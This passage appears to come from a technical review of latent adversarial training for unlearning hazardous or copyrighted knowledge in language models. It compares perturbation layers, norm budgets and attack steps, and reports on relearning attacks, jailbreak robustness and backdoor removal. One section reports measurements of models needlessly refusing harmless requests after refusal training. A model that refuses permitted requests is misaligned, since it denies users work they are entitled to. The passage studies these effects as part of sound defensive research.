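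Adding a retain loss nearly eliminated the drop. On Llama-3, the adversary lowered NPO's score by 3.0 points with the prediction loss and by 7.8 with the KL loss. The retain texts are ordinary prose, so training on them probably protects the model's writing in general.

Without a retain loss, GA on Llama-3.1 raised the entropy score from 695.2 to 726.6, and to 730.1 with the adversary, while factuality fell to less than half its original level. This badly damaged model has the highest score in the table on RWKU's fluency measure. Its answers may have been longer, more random, or both. In *RWKU*'s experiments, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer invented facts about the target, similarly raised entropy from 705.8 to 725.9 and halved factuality.

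Gradient ascent does not always raise entropy. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) tests it on Llama-2-7B and shows an example of repetitive, low-quality text. A collapsing model can get stuck in a loop, which lowers the entropy score, or produce varied nonsense, which raises it. The measure is still used, and *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), for example, calls it a proxy for fluency.

### A classifier that detects gibberish

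An alternative is to score the text with another model. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) measured perplexity, which is how hard the generated text is for a reference model to predict. Fluent text is usually easy to predict, but so is one character repeated hundreds of times. The paper therefore marked the score "not meaningful" whenever a single repeated character made up more than 80% of the text.

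Li, Zhang and colleagues use a classifier trained to recognise gibberish. In their results a higher score means more fluent text.

| Model | TOFU | MUSE news | MUSE books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| RMU | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| LAT | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AGTAO | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

*Classifier fluency from Li, Zhang and colleagues.*

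LAT scored 0.05 or 0.06 lower than RMU on all three tests. This drop is smaller than the one from the original model to RMU, which was 0.11 to 0.18 and involved no adversary. LAT's adversary may not account for all of the further drop.

The meaning of the gap depends on which answers the classifier scored, and the group's definition of the measure does not specify this. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) describes a similar classifier score in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a software library for testing unlearning methods, as a measure of fluency on the forget set. If Li, Zhang and colleagues did the same, their scores mainly reflect what the models write about the forgotten topic. RMU is expected to cause some gibberish on that topic, which need not mean that the model writes worse about other topics.

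The classifier also does not measure whether an answer is correct or useful. On MUSE news, plain GA scored 0.61, slightly above LAT, although the GA model had lost all measured knowledge of the retain set and the LAT model had kept some.

In AGTAO, the adversary appears to have improved fluency. On TOFU, the method scored 0.90 for fluency with both the adversary and the penalty on conflicting updates, 0.81 without the adversary, and 0.31 without the penalty, so the penalty made a much larger difference. Removing the gate that switches the adversary on and off lowered the score to 0.75. SimNPO, a separate baseline with neither the adversary nor the penalty, scored 0.21.

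Refusals might explain some of the improvement. Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GA answers a question about a forgotten author with gibberish, while AGTAO gives a fluent, explicit refusal. A gibberish detector should score such a refusal highly. Refusing is the desired behaviour when the question is about the forgotten topic, but the detector would score a refusal of a harmless question just as highly.

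### Long answers and conversation

Che and colleagues' comparison of RMU with and without a latent adversary is the most direct test of how the adversary affects a model's writing after unlearning. They saved eight checkpoints during each training run and reported the one that best balanced forgetting and general ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
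| Original | 70 | 64 | 41 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 59 | 42 | 6.8 |
| RMU with adversary | 32 | 60 | 39 | 7.1 |

*Accuracy in per cent, and MT-Bench out of 10, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from Che and colleagues.*

The adversarial version wrote slightly better but also removed less hazardous knowledge. RMU lost about 0.23 points on MT-Bench for every 10 points of hazardous knowledge it removed, and the adversarial version lost about 0.18. This difference is too small to count as an advantage with only one reported checkpoint per version. Checkpoint selection also favoured good writing, because MT-Bench made up half of the general-ability score. Still, the comparison shows no sign that the adversary made long answers worse.

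Some methods without a latent adversary preserved writing quality better than either version of RMU. Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking method described earlier, made the model forget as much as plain RMU did and left it with a score of 7.6 on MT-Bench.

Testing long answers also helps when choosing settings. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* accepted a checkpoint only if it scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. The two collapsed models in Che and colleagues' experiment would have met the MMLU requirement but failed the MT-Bench one.

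MT-Bench questions are general, so they would not reveal poor writing confined to subjects near the forgotten topic. Two papers test this more directly. *CRISP* (2025) has the model continue 100 partial sentences on biosecurity and 100 on cybersecurity, covering both harmful and general subtopics, and scores the fluency of up to 50 tokens of each continuation. *OBLIVIATE* (2025) uses GPT-4o to grade fluency on questions specific to the Harry Potter books and WMDP. Running either test on the same unlearning method with and without an adversary would show whether the adversary affects writing near the forgotten topic.

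Training against jailbreaks uses the same kind of adversary for a different purpose, but it provides further evidence about conversational quality. Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on a single-turn version of MT-Bench. The original model scored 8.39. It scored 8.36 after plain refusal training and 8.29 after refusal training with attacks on the embeddings and inner layers. The standard errors over three runs were 0.09 and 0.13 respectively, so the 0.07 difference between the two trained versions could easily be chance.

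The jailbreak training also included a KL loss on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. Che and colleagues' unlearning experiment used Wikipedia for its general retain texts, which does not train a model on conversation. Unlearning may therefore cause a larger drop in quality than the small one seen in jailbreak training.

### Needless refusal

A model trained to withhold information may also refuse harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this with harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of harmful ones. The original Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 97.6% of them. Compliance was 93.6% after plain refusal training, 94.4% when training also included attacks on the embeddings, and 96.2% when it included attacks on the inner layers as well. The attacks may have reduced needless refusals, but the standard errors of 1.6 to 3.5 points are too large to confirm this. On Llama-3-8B,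 both versions complied with almost every request.

The group counted refusals by searching answers for typical refusal phrases. This method counts garbled answers and unusually worded refusals as compliance if they contain no such phrase. Llama-3's high MT-Bench score makes widespread gibberish unlikely for that model.

In unlearning, the risk to text quality depends on what the forget loss trains the model to say. *RWKU* found that models unlearned with GA or NPO usually gave wrong answers about the forgotten person, while models fine-tuned to say they do not know usually refused. Full fine-tuning on such refusals lowered the entropy score on general instructions from 705.8 to 588.1, although factuality rose from 53.5% to 59.3%. The model had kept its knowledge, so the lower entropy probably came from shorter answers or from refusals of instructions unrelated to the forgotten person.

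*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* reports a similar drop in a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. The median entropy score was 4.75 bits with a reward based on the wording of the answer, compared with 6.77 bits with a reward designed to discourage refusals. Median forgetting was the same in both cases, and general ability was nearly the same.

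## Experiments that vary the perturbation layer

The layer that the adversary perturbs determines how much the adversary can change the output, and so how much the outer step must change the model to resist it. Several groups have varied this layer, but they measured forgetting more thoroughly than retained ability, and they disagree about the earliest layers.

### What changes with depth

In a 32-layer model, a perturbation at layer 4 passes through 28 more layers before it reaches the output, and one at layer 30 passes through only two. If the perturbation $\delta$ is small, it changes the output by approximately

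$$J_{32}\,J_{31}\cdots J_{l+1}\,\delta$$

where each matrix $J$ describes how one layer responds to a small change in its input. Every layer can enlarge the change or shrink it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* derives a similar result for random noise, whose effect on the output depends on the same product of matrices. An adversary can do more than random noise because it searches for a direction that the later layers turn into the forgotten text.

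Even random noise can severely damage a model's output when it is added at shallow layers. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) adds noise to the activations of a finished model to check for leftover knowledge. The noise made the model output random characters when added at shallow layers, and the check worked less well at deeper layers. The paper settled on layer 12.

Activations also grow with depth, so a fixed norm budget allows a smaller relative change in later layers. Dang and colleagues found that the average activation vector for forget texts had a length below 6.5 in the early layers (3 to 10) and above 6.5 from layer 11 onwards. A perturbation of length 1 is therefore more than about 15% of the activation's length in the early layers and a smaller share later. They also added a fixed noise vector to the activations of three models, and it caused a smaller relative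 change in deeper layers.

Early layers mostly represent the words themselves, middle layers represent more of their meaning, and the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token. A perturbation in the middle layers might therefore act on a concept, while one in the last layers might only make a particular word more likely.

Computing the adversary's gradient requires backpropagating from the output to the perturbation layer. Perturbing a deeper layer shortens this path and saves computation, but it leaves fewer layers that can learn to resist the perturbation. The layers below the perturbation still receive updates, but their activations are the same whether or not the adversary is present. With a perturbation at layer 30, only the last two layers can learn to resist it.

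### Layer 4 on RWKU and layer 10 on TOFU

Yuan and colleagues varied the perturbed layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from layer 0, the embedding layer, to layer 30. Shallow layers worked best, except for the embedding layer, which was entirely ineffective. As the perturbation moved deeper, the results approached those of training without an adversary. They used layer 4 in their main experiments.

Yuan and colleagues argue that shallow layers work better because perturbing them has a larger effect on the output, which makes the perturbation easier to optimise. Their explanation for the failure at the embedding layer is less convincing. They argue that a perturbation there alters the whole prompt, whereas a real attacker only adds a suffix. But a perturbation at layer 4 can also alter the activations of the whole prompt, and training against embedding attacks does work for refusal. When Sheshadri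 and colleagues trained Llama-2 against embedding attacks alone, an automated jailbreak method that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded 3.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% after R2D2, which trains against attacks on the prompt itself. The embedding layer may instead have failed in Yuan and colleagues' sweep because the perturbation budget did not suit it.

The sweep measured forgetting and neighbour knowledge, but not reasoning, factuality or fluency, and it covered only one unlearned model. RWKU has an average of about 57 neighbour questions per person, so a neighbour score near 70% has a sampling error of around six points. The sweep can therefore show a large difference between shallow and deep layers, but not reliably which of several nearby layers preserves the most neighbour knowledge.

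Li, Zhang and colleagues got a different result with AGTAO on Llama-2-7B-chat, using TOFU's invented authors. Perturbing layer 10 of 32, 31% of the way through the model, worked best, while perturbing layers 0 to 2 or 20 to 30 worked poorly. The researchers call layer 10 the "semantic entry", the point where the model moves from processing syntax to processing meaning. For their 2-billion-parameter model, they used layer 4. This is either 22% or 15% of the way through, because the paper gives the model two names, which belong to versions with 18 and 26 layers.

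The group argues that perturbations in layers 0 to 2 affect only the features of individual words. However, later layers build representations of meaning from those features, so an early perturbation can still change the meaning. The group also argues that a perturbation near the output limits how well backpropagation can update the weights. But the outer step's backward pass crosses the whole network wherever the perturbation enters. A more likely reason for the weak results is that few layers are left to learn resistance. The group's discussion of the sweep covers only resistance to recovering the knowledge and gives no utility score for any layer.

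In both sweeps, perturbing the embedding layer or the late layers worked poorly, and the best layer was in the first third of the network. The results differ for the first few layers after the embeddings. Both models have 32 layers, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-chat |
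| Knowledge to forget | Real people, known from pretraining | Invented authors, learned by fine-tuning |
| Limit on the perturbation | Total length ($L_2$ norm) | Largest single entry ($L_\infty$ norm) |
| Forget loss | GA or NPO | A loss of the SimNPO form |
| Attack steps in the main runs | 6 | 4 |
| Other parts of the method | None | Penalty on conflicting updates, gate for the adversary |

*Differences between the two layer sweeps.*

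Any of these differences could change which layer works best. Facts learned in a short fine-tuning run may be stored at different depths from facts about celebrities that appeared many times in pretraining. The type of limit could also matter. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 allows a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of up to 6.4, because every entry can change by 0.1. A perturbation of that size might overwhelm the small activations of the first layers but be reasonable at layer 10. Neither paper describes choosing a new limit for each layer, so both sweeps may have varied the adversary's relative strength along with its depth.

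No study separates these explanations. A useful experiment would test both types of limit on both benchmarks, using the same model and forget loss and setting the budget at each layer to a fixed fraction of the activation's length.

### Perturbing several layers at once

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. After trying different choices, they generally used four evenly spaced layers. To remove backdoors, for example, they perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. They do not report scores for the choices they rejected, so readers cannot tell from this rule how each layer affected general ability.

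The advantage of perturbing four layers is hard to interpret because each layer had its own norm budget. Layers in these models add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so a perturbation at layer 4 is still present at layer 28 unless a layer in between cancels it. Four perturbations of length $\epsilon$ that point the same way can add up to one of length $4\epsilon$. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a stronger adversary, which a larger budget at a single layer might also have provided.

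In their refusal experiments on Llama-2, adding attacks on the four inner layers to an attack on the embeddings raised the MMLU score but lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.2 to 5.9 out of 10. The standard errors were below 0.1, so the drop is probably real, though small. The effect could be different in unlearning.

### How RMU depends on its own layer

The layer at which RMU itself is applied matters even without an adversary. Dang and colleagues varied this layer from 3 to 31 in Zephyr-7B and kept the random target vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ at its usual length of 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but was ineffective from layer 11 onwards.

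The cause was the length of the activations. In the early layers they were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them until they approached the target. In later layers they were already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed. One possible reason is that RMU trains only three layers. Those layers can easily add a large vector to the residual stream, but to shorten the activations they must cancel what all the earlier layers have added.

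Adaptive RMU, which the same group developed, makes the target's length proportional to the original activation. For each forget text $x_f$, the target becomes

$$\beta\,\|h_{frozen}(x_f)\|\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $h_{frozen}(x_f)$ is the frozen model's activation at the chosen layer. With $\beta=5$, the target is always five times as long as the original activation. On Zephyr-7B, this lowered WMDP biology accuracy by an average of 15.6 points more than ordinary RMU at layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, biology accuracy was 23.7% with adaptive RMU and 28.8% with ordinary RMU, while MMLU was 55.0% and 56.8%, so the stronger forgetting again came with a lower general score.

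Dang and colleagues report MMLU scores for every layer of three other models. Theirs is the most complete layer sweep of retained ability, but it involves no adversary. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | RMU layer | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original model | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
| | 7 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| | 10 | 65.1 | 32.5 | 61.8 |
| | 20 | 60.8 | 39.0 | 61.9 |
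| | 21 | 33.7 | 28.6 | 60.8 |
| | 31 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 62.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| | 7 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| | 11 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| | 12 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 54.5 |
| Yi-6B | Original model | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| | 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| | 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| | 9 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 56.8 |

*Accuracy of adaptive RMU in per cent, from Dang and colleagues.*

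Early layers generally forgot more, but neighbouring layers could give very different results. In Mistral, moving RMU from layer 11 to layer 12 raised MMLU by 19.4 points and weakened biology forgetting by only 3.8 points. In Yi, applying RMU at layer 7 or 9 removed the biology knowledge, while applying it at layer 8 left almost all of it. Gradual changes in what the activations encode or how large they are would not explain these jumps. They may come from variation between training runs or from settings that suited some layers better. A layer sweep for a latent adversary could be just as irregular, so a result at one layer is weak evidence about the next.

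The retain set also affected which layers worked. In another sweep on Zephyr-7B, the group replaced Wikipedia text with benign biology and cybersecurity texts. Biology accuracy stayed above 60% at almost every layer. At layers 6 and 10 it fell below 30%, but MMLU also fell, from 58.1% to about 30%. The group attributes these results to overlap between the forget and retain sets, which on average shared 20.8% of single words for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. RMU changes activations on the forget set while preserving those on the retain set, which is hard at any layer when the texts are so similar.

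### Placing an adversary before RMU's layer

Sheshadri and colleagues' rule of perturbing four evenly spaced layers cannot apply to RMU. In Zephyr-7B, RMU's forget loss depends on the activations at layer 7, so an adversary at layer 8 or later would have no effect on it. The group got its best results by attacking layer 6. Attacking layer 5 prevented unlearning unless the group used a smaller norm budget.

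They do not explain this failure, but the RMU loss suggests a reason. Let $h$ be the unperturbed activation of a forget text at layer 7, and let $D$ be the shift that the adversary's perturbation has caused by the time it reaches that layer. The forget loss is then

$$\|h + D - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2$$

and training could fail as follows:

1. The adversary finds a perturbation at layer 5 that makes the forget text more likely. Layers 6 and 7 carry it forward and may enlarge it, which gives the shift $D$.
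2. The outer step holds the perturbation fixed. It can bring the loss to zero by moving $h$ to $c\,\mathbf{u}-D$ instead of $c\,\mathbf{u}$.
3. The vector $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the same for every text, but $D$ differs between texts and changes with every new search. If $D$ is short, all the targets lie close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$ and training still moves the activations there. If $D$ is longer than $c\,\mathbf{u}$, the targets are scattered in different directions.
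4. After each update, the adversary searches again and can find a shift that offsets the change. Successive updates then pull the weights in different directions and partly cancel.
5. The retain term has a weight of 1,200 and opposes large changes to the weights. The unperturbed activations therefore stay far from $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and the model keeps the knowledge.

An invented example shows why moving the attack by one layer could change the outcome. Suppose each layer makes the perturbation 1.5 times as long and the budget is 4. An attack at layer 6 crosses one layer and causes a shift of length 6 at layer 7, slightly less than the length of $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which is 6.5. An attack at layer 5 crosses two layers and causes a shift of length 9. The budget would have to drop to about 2.7 to bring the shift back to 6. The activations at layer 5 are probably also smaller, so the same budget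 disturbs them more.

Putting the adversary at layer 7 would remove the amplification, but then no layer between the perturbation and the loss could learn to resist it. The equation in Sheshadri and colleagues' appendix adds the perturbation directly to the matched activations, but their text places it one layer earlier. Layer 6 may work best because it leaves one trained layer to learn resistance while keeping amplification low.

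Scores for general ability are reported only for the final RMU setting, so it is unknown whether the smaller budget at layer 5 would have preserved more of that ability. Adaptive RMU could help test this because it works at more layers, so researchers could move RMU's layer while keeping the adversary at a fixed distance from it.

### Perturbing selected attention heads

An adversary can also perturb part of a layer. Each layer has many attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou (2026) add perturbations to selected heads while using RMU to unlearn WMDP biology from Zephyr-7B.

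To choose the heads, they freeze the model and train scaling factors that amplify each head's output to make the forget texts more likely. A penalty keeps most factors near zero. The heads with the largest factors should matter most for the hazardous knowledge, and many were in layers 5 to 9. The adversary then adjusts a vector for each selected head to make the model's predictions on forget texts resemble the original model's. A penalty on the size of these vectors replaces the fixed norm budget.

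The next table compares the selected heads with perturbations at fixed depths. The last two columns show accuracy after fine-tuning on 25 or 50 forget texts.

| Where the adversary acts | Unlearned | After 25 texts | After 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 34.9 | 52.8 | 62.2 |
| Middle layers | 31.8 | 50.2 | 60.8 |
| Late layers | 30.6 | 58.5 | 63.6 |
| All layers | 35.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 |
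| Selected heads | 29.9 | 46.6 | 57.8 |

*WMDP biology accuracy in per cent, calculated from Tian and Zhou's results. The original model scored 64.6%.*

Perturbing late layers gave almost no lasting protection. After 50 texts the model scored 63.6%, compared with 63.9% for RMU without the adversary, as one would expect if RMU's loss depends only on layer 7. Perturbing all layers gave better protection but weaker initial forgetting. Within a single layer, perturbing all heads instead of selected ones had the same effect. Accuracy was 36.1% instead of 29.9% after unlearning, and 56.9% instead of 57.8% after 50 texts. As in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, an adversary with more influence made unlearning harder.

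After 50 texts, the selected heads have an advantage of only 1.1 points over all layers, and both models have recovered most of the lost knowledge. The description of the method is also incomplete. The printed algorithm updates the weights using the ordinary RMU loss without the perturbations, so the adversary would have no effect on the weights. The program presumably keeps the perturbations during that step, since the results differ from plain RMU's.

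Both of Tian and Zhou's sweeps measured only forgetting, before and after fine-tuning, and neither tested general ability or neighbour knowledge. Adaptive RMU at layer 11 of Mistral would have looked successful on forgetting alone, with biology accuracy of 27.6%, but it also lowered MMLU by 23.6 points.

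## Experiments that vary the norm budget, the attack steps and the schedule

The perturbation layer determines where the adversary acts. The adversary's strength depends on the norm budget, the number of attack steps, and the schedule that switches it on and off during training. Little is known about how these settings affect general ability, because most published sweeps measure only forgetting.

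### What the norm budget controls

Let $g$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget text with respect to the activations. If the norm budget $\epsilon$ is small, the loss changes almost linearly, and the adversary can lower it by at most about

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

When the norm budget $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the attack barely changes the activations, so the model trains on practically the same ones as in ordinary unlearning. The attack steps then use computation without adding robustness.

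A very large budget causes a different problem. The activations for a sentence about Harry Potter encode its meaning, and the adversary should strengthen any trace of the forgotten knowledge in them. A perturbation with several times the norm of the activations overwhelms that meaning. The adversary can then find a vector that makes the later layers produce the forget text from almost any input, much as a prompt containing the answer would. The outer step then trains the model to suppress the text under activations that no real prompt produces, which is close to training on noise.

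*FedAU2* (2025) describes the same two failures in a method for removing users' sensitive attributes from recommender systems. A budget that is too large obscures features the system needs and makes the updates noisy, while one that is too small leaves the attributes in place. The budget here is the strength of a reversed gradient rather than the length of a vector, so only the general pattern applies to language models.

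Sheshadri and colleagues publish neither the budgets they chose in their sweeps nor the scores at the ones they rejected.

### Converting between published budgets

Yuan and colleagues limit the perturbation's total length, the $L_2$ norm, while Li, Zhang and colleagues limit its largest entry, the $L_\infty$ norm. For a vector with $d$ entries, Yan and colleagues use the standard inequality

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\;\|\delta\|_\infty$$

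With 4,096 activations per token, $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so a limit of 0.1 on each entry gives the maximum length of 6.4 mentioned earlier. Li, Zhang and colleagues' adversary probably comes close to the maximum length, because each of its attack steps moves every entry by the same amount. A length limit of 6.4 also allows attacks of a different shape, such as putting the whole perturbation into one entry, at 64 times the per-entry limit.

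It is also unclear whether the length limit that Sheshadri and colleagues place on $\delta$ applies to each token or to the whole text, because they describe the activations as a matrix with one row per token and do not specify which length they limit. The table shows the largest perturbation that each kind of limit allows for a text of 500 tokens.

| Limit | Largest single entry | Length on one token | Length over the whole text |
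|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on each entry | 0.1 | 6.4 | 143 |
| 0.01 on each entry | 0.01 | 0.64 | 14.3 |
| Length 2 on each token | 2 | 2 | 44.7 |
| Length 2 on the whole text | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Maximum perturbation sizes, calculated for 4,096 activations per token.*

A norm limit on the whole text becomes stricter for each token as the text gets longer. If the adversary spreads a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2 evenly over 500 tokens, the perturbation to each token has a norm of only 0.09.

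Activation norms grow with depth, so papers could make their norm budgets comparable by stating them as a fraction of the typical activation norm at the perturbed layer.

### A paired comparison with a stated budget

Yuan, Sheshadri, Li and their colleagues do not report numerical values for their norm budgets. Yan and colleagues ran RMU with Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary, using an $L_2$ limit of 2 at layer 7. They unlearned the Harry Potter books from the MUSE benchmark and measured how much the model still knew about the retain set. The original model scored 69.4, compared with 14.9 after plain RMU and 46.4 after RMU with the adversary. The adversary also lowered the score on questions about the books from 10.9 to 6.0 and lengthened the average training step from 7.8 to 10.1 seconds.

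This gain of 31.5 points is far larger than any benefit in the earlier paired comparisons, and a poor baseline probably explains much of it. When Li, Zhang and colleagues tested plain RMU on the same books, it kept more than half of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Yan and colleagues tuned RMU's retain weight but do not describe how they configured the adversarial version, so the two runs may differ in more than the adversary.

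The adversary did not protect against relearning. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on 100 forget examples, the model reproduced the books' text with a ROUGE score of 91.9 when trained without the adversary and 93.9 when trained with it, compared with 99.7 for the original model. The choice of layer may be responsible, because an adversary at RMU's usual layer leaves no layer in between that could be trained to resist it.

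### A limit scaled to natural variation

An ordinary length limit treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a limit that takes this into account. They applied principal component analysis to the activations of Harry Potter text and of its generic rewriting, which gives a set of directions $v_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the activations along each one. The adversary then searches in a rescaled ("whitened") space for a vector $z$, and the perturbation is

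$$\delta = \sum_i \sigma_i z_i v_i, \qquad \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon=1$, the adversary could move the activations by 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 5, but only by 0.1 along one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The aim was to make the adversary use meaningful features of the text instead of directions in which the activations vary little.

| Measure | Ordinary limit, without → with adversary | Scaled limit, without → with adversary |
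|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 45.6 → 43.9 | 43.2 → 44.0 |
| Familiarity, Spanish questions | 0.038 → 0.012 | 0.043 → 0.035 |
| Familiarity, jailbreak prompts | 0.066 → 0.034 | 0.052 → 0.050 |
| Familiarity, summaries in the prompt | 0.116 → 0.039 | 0.130 → 0.119 |
| Familiarity, original text in the prompt | 0.032 → 0.028 | 0.095 → 0.083 |

*Harry Potter unlearning in Llama-2-7B-chat, from Sheshadri and colleagues. Lower familiarity means less remaining knowledge.*

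Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that scaling weakened unlearning but improved the trade-off with general performance. The weaker unlearning is clear from the familiarity scores, but the better trade-off is doubtful. MMLU scores with the adversary were almost identical under the two limits (43.9% and 44.0%). The adversary appears less harmful in the scaled experiment only because the baseline without it was 2.4 points lower there.

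The baseline has no adversary, so the limit on the adversary cannot have affected it. Sheshadri and colleagues also switched to LoRA in this experiment, which probably lowered the baseline and may have weakened the unlearning. Testing both limits with the same LoRA setup would show the effect of scaling, which they think may suit unlearning especially well.

### The number of attack steps

Yuan and colleagues varied the number of attack steps for one unlearned Llama-3 model. Forgetting improved and then got worse as the number rose, but it was always better than without the adversary. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar sweep on TOFU and found that four steps worked best, whereas Yuan and colleagues used six in their main experiments.

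The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the effect of an attack step depends on its size. A perturbation that starts near zero and moves $\alpha$ per step needs at least $\epsilon/\alpha$ steps to reach the norm limit $\epsilon$. Until then, each extra step works like an increase in the norm budget. After that, further steps can only improve the perturbation's direction. Neither group reports $\alpha$.

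Larger budgets also need more steps for an accurate search. Yan and colleagues derive a bound for an adversary that treats the loss as linear and takes a single step. With a limit of $\epsilon$ on each entry, the highest loss that this approximation predicts differs from the true maximum by at most

$$\frac{C}{2}\,d\,\epsilon^2$$

where $C$ measures how quickly the gradient changes from place to place. For $d=4096$, the bound is about $0.2C$ when $\epsilon=0.01$, the value Yan and colleagues used, and about $20C$ when $\epsilon=0.1$. One step can therefore be enough for a small budget, while a budget ten times larger may need several.

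Yuan and colleagues do not explain why too many steps weaken forgetting. As with large budgets, a likely reason is that the updates train the model on activations far from those that real questions produce. The decline could also be partly due to chance, because a forget score near 40% from a single model has a sampling error of roughly six points.

With NPO, a stronger adversary also keeps the model changing for longer. If $r$ is the forget text's current probability divided by its original probability, NPO multiplies the gradient by

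$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and unlearning has lowered the log-probability of a forget text by 20. The multiplier has fallen from 1 to 0.24. An adversary that reverses half of that drop raises the multiplier to 0.54, which makes the update more than twice as strong. This could help explain why the adversary made NPO forget so much more on RWKU. The larger multiplier also removes part of the fading that protects NPO from collapse, which may be one reason neighbour knowledge fell as well.

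Yuan and colleagues measured forgetting and neighbour knowledge at each number of steps, but discuss only forgetting. Li, Zhang and colleagues don't report utility scores for each number of steps. How the number of steps affects general ability therefore remains unknown.

### Random perturbations

In Yuan and colleagues' sweep, training with zero attack steps still improved forgetting compared with ordinary unlearning. In that setting, the model trained under the small random vector from which the adversary normally starts its search. If random vectors work nearly as well as optimised ones, developers could skip the attack steps and avoid almost all of the extra computation.

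The result is surprising, because a random vector is a very weak attack. In 4,096 dimensions, only about 1/64 of its length typically lies along the gradient, and it is as likely to point uphill as downhill. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* derives the average effect of small random noise on the loss $\ell$. The linear part cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z+v)] \approx \ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

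where $z$ is the activation, $v$ the noise, $\mu$ its variance, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The paper assumes that the loss curves upwards around $z$, in which case noise makes the forget text less likely on average. Random noise would then disrupt the forgotten knowledge and not restore it, so any benefit must have another source. One possibility is that the model learns to suppress the text in a small region around each activation instead of at a single point.

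Yuan and colleagues' comparison confounds the perturbation's direction with its length, because attack steps change both. A fairer control would use random and optimised perturbations of the same length and compare their effects on forgetting, neighbour knowledge, general ability and relearning.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that direction matters, but that a weak attack can still be useful. Sheshadri and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted adversaries in refusal training on Llama-3. The untargeted adversary harmed general performance less and gave similar or slightly lower robustness against most attacks, but much lower robustness against optimised prompt suffixes and prompts that supplied the beginning of a harmful answer.

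*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a weaker attack for unlearning in image classifiers, replacing a ten-step attack with a variant of the fast gradient sign method, which normally takes one step. The method then removed training images less successfully but still outperformed earlier methods. To make a language model's safe behaviour more robust, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) added random vectors to the activations of selected layers, without searching for an attack, and trained the model to give its original response anyway.

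Random noise can also be used in the retain term, as in the method described earlier, which protects answers to benign questions that contain a forgotten word. This use therefore does not show whether noise can replace an adversary on forget texts.

### Warm-up and a gate for the adversary

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary does the most harm early in unlearning, when the weights change quickly. Attacks at this stage could enlarge the swings in the gradient and make the model collapse before it becomes robust. AGTAO therefore controls the adversary as follows:

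1. During the first of five epochs, the adversary stays off and the model trains on the ordinary losses and the penalty on conflicting updates.
2. At the end of that epoch, the program records the length of the gradient of the unlearning loss and sets a threshold at 0.6 times this value.
3. In the remaining epochs, the adversary runs only when the gradient is shorter than the threshold.

The group tested the components of AGTAO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat. Forget quality is the logarithm of TOFU's p-value, so values closer to zero are better. Remaining knowledge is the average of four measures of how well the model can still reproduce the forget set.

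| Version | Forget quality | Remaining knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.43 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| No gate | −20.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| No adversary | −31.59 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| No penalty on conflicting updates | −10.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Strict projection instead of the penalty | −11.39 | 0.03 | 0.83 |

*AGTAO with parts removed or replaced, from Li, Zhang and colleagues.*

The logarithm of a p-value of 0.05 is −3.0 in natural logarithms and −1.3 in base 10, so the test could clearly distinguish even the full method's model from one retrained without the forget set.

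Without the gate, remaining knowledge rose from 0.01 to 0.60, so more adversarial training produced less forgetting. An overly strong adversary also kept the model from unlearning when Yuan and colleagues took too many attack steps, and when Sheshadri and colleagues used too large a budget two layers before RMU's layer. A developer who checked only MMLU could miss this failure, because a model that has unlearned little may also have lost little general ability.

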